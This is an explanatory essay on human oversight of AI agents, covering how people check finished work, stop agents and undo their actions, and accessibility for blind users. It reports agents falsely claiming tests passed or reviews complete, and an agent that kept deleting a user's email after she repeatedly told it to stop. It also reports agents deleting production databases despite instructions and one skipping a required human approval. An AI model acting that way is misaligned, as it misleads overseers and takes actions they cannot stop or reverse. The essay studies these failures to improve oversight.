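Newcomers who used Operator and Manus similarly complained that important steps were hard to find in long logs. Adding detail won't solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examines how people locate errors in such logs, but while work is in progress, the more pressing need is to make the few decisions that matter stand out.

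### What participation costs

Taking part in an agent's work uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people who could both edit plans and review actions took longer than the expected 30 minutes, and the researchers paid them for an extra ten. This group got the right result in 56% of tasks, compared with 54% for people who left everything to the agent. Involvement in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

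The demand on users' attention is harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether the agent's steps are safe and correct. They also cite research showing that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgements to careful analysis mid-task. The secretary may therefore come to click through pauses as automatically as approval prompts.

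Checking during the work can also save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2026) presents a model that places checks where they should minimise the total time for a job, including the time to diagnose mistakes, correct them and redo the work. In an experiment with 48 people, this approach cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

In a simplified example, an agent takes 12 steps of one minute each, and a mistake at step 3 spoils everything after it. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo ten steps. If she checks after every fourth step, it has to redo only two, which saves eight minutes. The two extra checks take a minute each, so they save time on average only if the chance of this mistake is above 25%, because 25% of eight minutes is two minutes. At a 5% chance, she spends two minutes to save an average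 of 24 seconds.

As agents become more reliable, frequent checks are therefore less likely to save time. But the calculation includes only time, and the secretary may gladly spend two minutes to avoid sending a child's medical details to the wrong parent. That is a reason to pause before actions like this, even if the agent rarely gets them wrong.

PISTA's rule for pausing would need some adjustment for her inbox, because almost every action there changes data. The agent could group the changes into one decision, such as "archive all shop mail older than a month", and show her the senders and the number of messages. She could judge that more easily than an Excel formula, though she would still have to notice the shop that sold her the laptop among the senders.

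A trial run might help the secretary notice what a plan leaves out. One of He and colleagues' participants wanted to plan, test, look at the result and plan again. The researchers similarly suggest that an agent simulate a run before the user decides whether to step in. The secretary's agent could archive the first hundred messages and stop. If she saw payroll notices among them, which the plan hadn't mentioned, she could put them back. She couldn't test replies to parents this way, so the agent would have to show her drafts before it sent any.

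## Checking finished work

Plans, pauses and live views help only users who are there to see them. Users often aren't, because they gave the job to an agent so they could do something else. They come back to a finished job and a short report, and have to decide whether the result is right.

### What a checker needs to know

Microsoft researchers had people ask an agent how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times a year. The answer is a dollar amount, and users can't tell from the amount alone whether it is correct.

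To check the agent's answer, the user needs some idea of what it depends on, such as the day of the visit and whether the family lives in Washington State. She also has to find the steps where a mistake is likely, such as looking up the child's ticket price, which is more error-prone than multiplying by four. The hardest part is noticing what the agent never looked at, because a trace lists only what it did. Someone who can write a clear request and approve a sensible plan may still be unable to do any of this.

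An agent's closing report is often a poor guide to what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the reports from more than 5,000 real coding sessions with logs of the agents' actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Any short report must omit most actions, but some also described things that hadn't happened, such as "All tests pass" when the agent had run no tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports.

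In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80% of these incomplete reviews, the agent's report either claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted problems, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose large, tedious collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates may be lower in everyday use.

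### Three small studies at Microsoft

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All the participants had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once in Magentic-UI, the prototype with editable plans and action guards. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting tuna recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium question in ten of twelve. The most common problem with the aquarium question, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington, one because the agent asked and the other because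 they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's own website but trusted it anyway.

The one failed pizza order is the clearest example of how a log can mislead. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log recorded that the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

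The log matched the order perfectly, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. It listed the actions the agent had counted as successful. A click on "add to cart" can fail without an error message, for example if the shop requires the customer to choose a sauce first, and an agent that doesn't check the cart afterwards may still record a success. The only way to find out that something was missing was to open the cart, which takes a few seconds. A blind user can't glance at the cart, and so depends much more on the agent's report.

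The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. A *flowchart* showed the main actions in order. A *citation* summary was a short text with links to marked screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers prepared all three by hand. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, then judged whether the agent's answers were right.

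| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best and took longest. But each design had its own three questions, so the specification may have had easier ones. The gap is also less certain than the percentages make it look, since 65% and 39% are 15 and 9 out of 23 judgements.

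For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as an effect size called *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, when people missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the old one. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by a spread of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85. The last column below shows the range of effects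 that fit the data reasonably well.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

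Accuracy rose by two judgements, from 35 correct out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting right answers. The larger effect on speed applies only when people caught an error, and its interval includes zero. The rise in confidence is the clearest result, but it is based on about 11 missed errors per interface.

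Samples this small can show that a failure happens and how, as with the participant who believed the log, but not which design is best. They can't rule out that the new interface makes people considerably better at checking, or somewhat worse. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

The researchers suspect, plausibly, that green ticks in the interface contributed to the extra confidence. The interface followed the agent's trace even where the trace was wrong, so it ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly recorded as met.

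### Hidden and obvious defects

*Looks Fine to Me* studied checking in a larger group. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a hidden defect but passed the supplied tests. In the remaining two, it had an obvious defect that made the tests fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

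To measure perceived oversight, the researchers asked people how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked. For behavioural oversight, they recorded whether people did things such as read the code or try their own examples. For effective oversight, they noted whether people fixed the defect.

Participants easily dealt with the obvious defects but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden ones. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly all of them had done some checking themselves.

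| How far participants got with a hidden defect | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. They missed the most defects early on, when they reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without a particular risk in mind. In one task, the agent's code added up members' charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the example nor testing a cancelled charge would expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed that defect, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped.

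People with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

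### Why a sensible process is persuasive

When participants in Microsoft's second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

That judgement may be sound, since a person would also answer the aquarium question by finding the prices, multiplying by the number of visits and comparing the totals. But the list of steps would look the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it, so a user who approves the method learns little about how well the agent carried it out.

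People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, they often verified the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots but missed an error elsewhere. Correct arithmetic can make a guessed price look more trustworthy.

An agent's report can add to the impression that its work is in order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Their measure was coarse, comparing only broad types of action such as reading and editing. Still, a user who compares the report with the plan she approved may be reassured that they match, even when the log shows that the agent did something else.

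Experiments on single AI answers show a similar but modest effect. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew something relevant that the AI did not. They agreed with the AI 77% of the time without seeing its reasoning and 81% of the time when they saw a short version of it. A longer version made almost no further difference.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each version of the experiment had 25 participants.

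| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only for the one-sided arguments, and with about 100 judgements in each cell, a difference of four points could easily be chance. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides, so showing both is worth testing on agents' reports.

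### Assumptions, evidence and independent checks

A list of assumptions can reveal what the agent didn't look at. "I assumed you live outside Washington" and "I estimated the youth price" are short, and the user can judge the first from her own knowledge. Participants in the Microsoft studies liked such lists and sometimes found errors with them. But the researchers wrote those lists, whereas a real agent would have to recognise its own assumptions, and agents that don't mention unread files may not mention guessed prices either. A short list can also look complete when it isn't, although two participants became suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions.

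Links to evidence have had mixed results. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for checking AI answers against a document. People relied less on the AI when they got relevant passages as well as the document than when they had the document alone, and more when they got an AI-written explanation. For answers that combined several pieces of information, accuracy was slightly lower with either aid than with the document alone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but also one in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer poorly.

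A better display can help with some kinds of checking. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about ten recorded sessions. They understood the sessions and located errors more accurately and quickly with a redesigned trace than with a standard log. These results are more encouraging than those of Microsoft's third study, perhaps because finding the cause of a problem is easier than deciding whether there is one.

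An independent check of the final state avoids relying on the agent's account. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a checker that starts after a computer-use agent has finished and inspects screens, files and databases directly. It treats the agent's message that the job is done as *asserted* evidence, which can guide the checker's search but can't establish success. A file or database that the checker has read is *attested* evidence. In the pizza case, the log entry would be asserted evidence and the contents of the cart would be attested.

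The checker rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. It accepted 7.7% of failed phone tasks as successes, compared with 15.4% for a model that judged only the observations it was given. It gave no verdict on 18% of the phone tasks, which could help users see which ones to check themselves.

Microsoft has a similar tool for web tasks, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It gives screenshots priority over the agent's claims and separately checks for unrequested side effects, such as extra items in a cart. It passed 1% to 8% of failed jobs, while two older checkers passed at least 22% and 45%.

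Developers built both tools mainly to train and evaluate agents, and neither study tested whether they help ordinary users. The tools also need access to the result, which a shop or mail service may not give them. They check the result against the request, so they can't reliably detect a wrong guess about something the user never mentioned. A checker could compare the secretary's mailbox before and after the job and list every sender she no longer receives mail from. The list could show that the safety bulletins had stopped, but she would have to recognise that she wanted them.

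### Whether better agents need less checking

A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, so a spot check is less likely to find one. Suppose the secretary looks at 50 messages chosen at random from the 2,870 that the agent archived. If about 140 of the 2,870 (5%) were archived by mistake, she has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only about 14 (0.5%) were, her chance falls to 22%. She is much better off with the more reliable agent, but she is also far more likely to find no mistakes and wrongly conclude that there are none.

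Success may also make people less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but occasionally showing users mistakes they have missed still seems more promising than telling them to be careful.

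More capable models don't necessarily report their work more honestly, either. In the two model families that Smyth and colleagues compared, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to hide an incomplete review. But in *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, the agent that succeeded most often was also the least likely to claim success after failing. It did so in 15% of its failed attempts, compared with 27% and 34% for the other two.

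As mistakes become rarer, checking everything equally makes less sense. The secretary knows which losses would matter, so she would learn more from searching the archive for mail from the district, the payroll office and parents than from reading 50 random messages. She could do that in a few minutes without opening the trace.

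## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

The secretary can search the archive to find out what went wrong after the agent has finished. If she notices the problem while the agent is still deleting, she needs to stop it. Summer Yue tried and failed to do this from her phone in February 2026.

### Three minutes in February

Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a chat app. According to PC Gamer, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to review her real inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to.

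The real inbox was much bigger. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the mail filled the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. OpenClaw then performed *compaction*, replacing the earlier part of the session with a shorter version. Yue's instruction to wait was in that earlier part and, by her account, got lost. The agent started clearing the inbox.

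Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's screenshot of her chat with the agent. She asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", and shut down all its processes.

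Accounts of the damage differ. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted to delete" them. In messages shown in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds. Yue may have been able to restore many of them. Nearly everything known about the case comes from her posts.

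### When "stop" is just another message

Compaction may explain why the agent didn't wait for approval, but not why it was still deleting at 6:03. By then, Yue's orders to stop were among the newest messages in the chat.

OpenClaw had a stop control. Sending only the word "stop" would have aborted the run, as someone on X pointed out to Yue afterwards. But this control shared a text box with ordinary conversation and responded only to certain exact phrases. "STOP OPENCLAW" apparently wasn't one of them, so the model received it as an ordinary message to interpret.

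A stop control that depends on the agent following another instruction has a serious design fault, because people use it when the agent isn't following instructions. It also shouldn't depend on a frightened person guessing the right words.

The developers responded quickly, adding "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases in the next release, along with stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists 20 English phrases and covers all three of Yue's orders. The phrase must still be the whole message, so "Stop, you're deleting my email" would presumably go to the model. This rule keeps "stop showing me the sports newsletter" from aborting a task, but a separate stop button would avoid the problem altogether.

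By default, OpenClaw now passes other messages to the model the next time the program calls it, which may be after the current command has finished. Users can instead choose to have any new message abort the run and start a fresh one. That setting would have helped Yue, but it would also have ended the job whenever she made a passing remark. For commands still running in the background, the documentation tells users to ask the agent to end them, so stopping them again depends on the agent acting on a message.

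Typed commands can work better if they look different from conversation. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a few words that trigger a fixed action, instead of going to the model as a request, when users type them with an exclamation mark in front right after the agent's name. One of these commands restarts a stuck session. Users still have to know the word, but they have less reason to think that any sentence with the same meaning will work.

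Yue's original instruction had the same weakness as her stop messages. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against other text. In another example they give, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the founder had told it to make no changes. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in OpenClaw's configuration files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. After the deletions, Yue's agent saved her rule in a memory file that survives compaction. This was an improvement, but the rule was still text for a model to read. A permission check outside the model could have blocked the deletions regardless of what the model remembered.

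### Counting failures to stop and undo

The inbox case is one of 695 incidents in the taxonomy by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, searched them for cases involving agents, and removed duplicates and cases that didn't fit. They included an incident only if a deployed agent had caused an actual failure or harm in its interactions with people.

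Two researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the groups more than 16 times to arrive at 12 *failure modes*. Five arise while the agent is working, four when something has gone wrong, and three over long use. The most common, with 261 incidents, was an agent doing more than the user had asked, which is similar to overreach.

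To test whether the categories were clear, the two researchers separately coded 139 incidents. They measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes. They then divided the other 556 incidents between them.

They also coded each incident by how much the agent did by itself. In *low-autonomy* incidents, a person took part at each step. In *high-autonomy* incidents, the agent led while people delegated, approved or watched. Four of the failure modes concern stopping the agent or undoing its actions.

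| Failure mode | What went wrong | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The problem was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and it didn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
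| No effective repair | Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

One incident can appear in several rows, so the counts don't add up to a total.

They aren't rates of occurrence either, because nobody knows how many times people used agents in total. The databases rely heavily on press reports, which favour severe harm, consumer products and stories in English. A company that stops its agent in time has little reason to tell a journalist. The search also missed incidents within the two databases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that share holds for the rest, they missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of those that qualified.

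High-autonomy incidents were only about a third of the corpus, but 54 of them were cases of "no timely intervention". This looks like the most striking result, though it partly follows from the definition of high autonomy, because an agent that does a lot between the points where a person is involved will more often finish something before the person can react. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so they involve different products as well as more autonomy. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts.

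The study defines agents broadly. Its low-autonomy cases include companion chatbots that continued sexual advances after users objected, and an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 am while its owner was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, so the neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it. Yue also couldn't regain control through the chat and had to get to the machine.

### What a slow stop costs

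The cost of a delay depends on how fast the agent is working. A simple estimate is:

**loss = actions per second × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time for it to take effect)**

As an illustration, suppose the last term is zero, an agent deletes two messages a second, and its user needs 15 seconds to notice. If she then needs 60 seconds to reach another device, she loses 2 × (15 + 60) = 150 messages. If she can reach a working button in five seconds, she loses 2 × (15 + 5) = 40.

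The stop button saves 110 messages from deletion. Even a button that worked instantly could not have saved the 30 messages the agent deleted before the user noticed, so a faster control can't replace a live view that makes deletions obvious.

In real products the last term may not be zero, because some agents finish the current command before they stop. Hercules' *Stop the Agent* announced that users could now stop the Hercules agent even in the middle of a long-running tool call. If a stop has to wait for a script with 30 seconds left to run, the agent sends 100 messages before it stops, instead of 40, even with the five-second button. Wang and colleagues also describe a bot at an Australian telecoms company that kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, so the last term kept growing.

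The estimate assumes that actions are small, similar and evenly spaced. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The whole sequence took about nine seconds, and the deletion was a single command, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Someone who needed 15 seconds to notice would have been about six seconds too late. Even pressing stop after one second would have helped only if the agent hadn't yet sent that command.

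The agent had found an access token, a digital key that lets programs use a service. PocketOS had obtained it to manage web domains, but it also allowed programs to delete the database. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss, and a delay before deletion would have made it reversible, but a better stop button would have done neither.

### What makes undo possible

PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, recovered its data after more than 30 hours of disruption. On Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that people who deleted a database through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent had used a different route, meant for programs, which deleted databases immediately and offered no undo.

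A human customer had made the same mistake earlier that month. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, the customer reported deleting the wrong storage volume, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and had no grace period. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes, which protects against mistakes by people and agents even if nobody notices them within seconds.

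Users can undo an agent's action when it hasn't fully taken effect or when an earlier state still exists. Four common designs make this possible.

| Design | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trash folder | Deleting moves an item, and the service erases it later | The agent empties the trash or uses a command that skips it |
| Snapshot | The software saves an earlier state that the user can return to | It covers only some of the data, or the agent deletes it too |
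| Draft | The agent writes a message but leaves sending to the user | The user sends it without reading it |
| Delayed sending | The message waits, so the user can still cancel it | The delay ends before the user notices |

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, and it erased a whole section of the user's disk. The command it used bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

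Snapshots suit tasks that only change files. According to GitHub, the command-line version of its Copilot agent takes a snapshot each time the user enters a prompt. The user can return to an earlier one by pressing Esc twice while the agent is idle. This restores the project's files but can't recall a sent email. It may also remove good changes made since the snapshot, including the user's own.

The loss estimate also gives a rough test of whether a sending delay is long enough. In the illustrative case, a 30-second delay is enough for a user with a nearby button, who needs 20 seconds to react, but useless to one who has to reach another device and needs 75 seconds. If nobody is watching, it may take hours to notice a problem, so an agent that sends mail overnight would need to hold it until morning, which is little different from leaving drafts.

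Some actions can't be undone by any of these designs. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore the member's place when its user asked. An agent at a financial company exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. Even if the company found and deleted a copy, the recipient would still know what was in it.

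Stopping an agent may leave its last action in effect. Coinrule's *Stop, close, duplicate, and delete*, a guide to agents that trade for their users, warns that "Stop" doesn't close an open position. The investment can keep losing money after the agent stops monitoring it, and the user needs a separate command to close it. Someone who presses Stop in a panic could easily think she has also closed the position.

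Undo can also depend on the agent that caused the problem. In its documentation, Replit suggests that users respond to an unwanted change by immediately asking the agent, in the same chat, to undo it. This is convenient when the agent has misunderstood a request, such as one for a button, but a poor choice when it has been misreporting its work, because the user would then need to check the repair as well.

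People also need to know whether there is anything to undo. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a post on Railway's support forum, danniel-porto reported that the company's agent had erased his data and told him to restore a backup, which he didn't have. The reply pointed out that the changes were marked "Discarded" in his screenshots, so the deletion had never happened. The safeguard had worked, but the agent's message was much easier to understand than the status label.

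### Stop controls in shipped agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) recorded the controls of 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others ran autonomously without any documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw an agent from use.

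Agents that operate a web browser were particularly hard to correct mid-task. Staufer and colleagues report that users of Perplexity's Comet and the Browser Use agent couldn't easily intervene or steer after sending a request and had to wait for the agent to finish. Five of the 30 agents offered a mode for watching critical actions in real time.

The AI Agent Index surveys documentation, so it may miss a good stop button that a company never describes and count a documented one that works badly. Its *Further Details* says that the researchers used public information and sometimes explored interfaces through accounts or demos, but ran no experiments. If OpenClaw's documentation mentioned the word "stop", OpenClaw would have counted as having a documented stop even on the day it kept deleting Yue's mail.

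These controls vary between products, according to current documentation. In GitHub's command-line agent, Ctrl+C stops the current operation at once, while Esc works in stages and can first close a dialog or clear waiting requests. This gives experienced users finer control, but a newcomer who presses Esc once may close a dialog without stopping the agent. When an agent keeps repeating itself, Replit tells users to press Stop, then open a command window and type "kill 1". Replit sells its agent partly to people who can't program, and they may not know what that command does.

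Public's *Managing Multiple Agents* (2026) describes agents that investors can pause, edit or delete at any time by moving the pointer over the agent and clicking three dots. The pause option is useful, but someone who needs it urgently has to know that the menu exists, and a blind investor may be unable to use a control that appears only visually.

The consumer agents launched in 2026 make these details matter to many more people. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained* lists several, including Meta's Muse, Microsoft's Autopilot and OpenAI's Dots. A Dot runs around the clock on its own computer in the cloud. When Dots launched in September, OpenAI said that users could step in at any time and open the Dot's computer to see what it was doing, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. But checking a remote computer is a slow way to find out which of several jobs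 needs attention.

In December, OpenAI announced an activity view for Dots where users can see current and finished tasks, see what the agent is monitoring, and stop tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* described the view as planned, while iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* said OpenAI had added it. Such a view keeps the stop control separate from the conversation and lets users end one task without stopping the others. Dots can also start separate jobs in OpenAI's other products, so stopping a task should also end the jobs it started.

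Users have less control over what a Dot has learned. They can ask it not to use a piece of information, but they can't delete individual memories. Engadget reports that they have to delete the whole Dot to clear its retained context. If the secretary's agent learned something wrong about which mail matters, she could only correct it in conversation or start again with a new agent.

### Between full delegation and shutdown

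Wang and colleagues argue that people need more of those in-between options. A user should be able to limit an agent before it acts, stop it while it acts, and reverse what it did. In the incidents they describe, products made it easy to hand over authority but offered few ways to take back part of it. For example, when Figma's design tool kept producing copies of Apple's weather app, the company switched off the whole feature.

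They also doubt that the usual safeguards are enough. All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, so lowering autonomy changes how a failure happens but doesn't prevent it. People can start approving prompts out of habit, or the one action that matters can lack a prompt. Sometimes an agent inherits permissions that let it bypass a check. At Amazon Web Services, a coding agent called Kiro had an engineer's elevated access and could skip the second person's approval normally required for production changes. It decided to delete and rebuild a system, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

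The incidents support the claim that such controls were missing, but they can't show how much the controls would help. Wang and colleagues didn't test any. Their corpus contains only failures, so it leaves out cases where someone pressed an ordinary stop button in time and lost nothing. It also leaves out the time people would have lost by using more restricted agents on jobs that went well.

A speed limit can make a job take much longer. At two messages a second, an agent needs 25 minutes to go through the secretary's 3,000 messages. If the limit were one message every five seconds, the agent would get through only 15 messages, instead of 150, in the 75 seconds she takes to react, but the whole job would take more than four hours. She might not mind if it ran overnight, but then she wouldn't be watching, so the slower pace would protect her much less.

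A narrower limit delays the job less. Suppose the agent is going to delete 300 of the messages permanently and archive the rest. If it slows down only for the deletions, the whole job takes about 48 minutes. The agent could instead pause after every 50 permanent deletions until she has looked at them. No more than 50 deletions would then go unreviewed, even if she has gone to lunch, but she would have up to six more approval prompts to click through.

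Limiting the kinds of action an agent can take has a different drawback, because it also blocks actions the user wants. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent that could only search would have given him a list, but it couldn't have bought the eggs if he had wanted them, and buying things is much of what these products are for. OpenAI already accepts this limit in one part of Dots, whose unprompted background research can read from connected apps but can't send messages or change anything.

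Vendors are also trying to interrupt users less. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Dots are now less likely to ask for permission users have already given. The same round of changes let Dots make purchases for some US subscribers. Asking fewer questions and having wider powers make an agent more useful, but users then rely more on being able to stop it and undo its actions for protection.

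The strongest case is for controls that barely interfere with an agent that is working properly. A stop button outside the chat doesn't slow the agent down, and neither does a two-day delay before the service erases deleted data. The delay does use storage, and someone who wants a medical record gone immediately needs another way to erase it. Vendors can justify both designs without a count of incidents. Speed limits and narrower powers make the agent slower or less capable for every user, so they make most sense for irreversible actions.

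Pausing an agent has little downside if it can resume where it left off. If stopping throws away half an hour of work, a user who is only half sure that something is wrong may keep watching instead. When an agent is deleting two messages a second, ten seconds of hesitation means 20 more deleted messages. The user might pause sooner if a false alarm wasted only the time spent checking.

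## Blind and low-vision users

Users have to notice that something is wrong before they can pause an agent, and most agents show what they are doing visually, through live video, a trace full of screenshots, and a pointer that jumps to whatever the agent is about to click. Blind users get none of this information unless a developer has converted it to text or sound. Users with low vision, who have some usable sight and may work with a magnifier, can miss activity outside the enlarged part of the screen.

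A blind user may have more to gain from an agent than a sighted user does. If a travel site's calendar works only with a mouse, an agent saves a sighted traveller a few minutes, but it gets a blind traveller a booking she couldn't have made without another person's help. She also has to rely on the agent to report the dates correctly.

### What agents make easier

Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility*, compared screen readers with conversational browsing in an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision people. In conversational browsing, the user asks for what she wants in ordinary words instead of stepping through a page's headings, links and buttons. Participants had more success with their tasks and a better experience with the conversational system, according to A11y explained (2026), in *AI agents promise digital independence, but what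 does the research actually show?*

This result is encouraging, particularly because the comparison was with a tool blind people already use. But the system was a research prototype, so the result doesn't show that a commercial agent can handle any website. Esposito and colleagues also contrast their approach with powerful autonomous tools that users don't see as safe. Their experiment therefore supports browsing by conversation more than handing a whole job to an agent.

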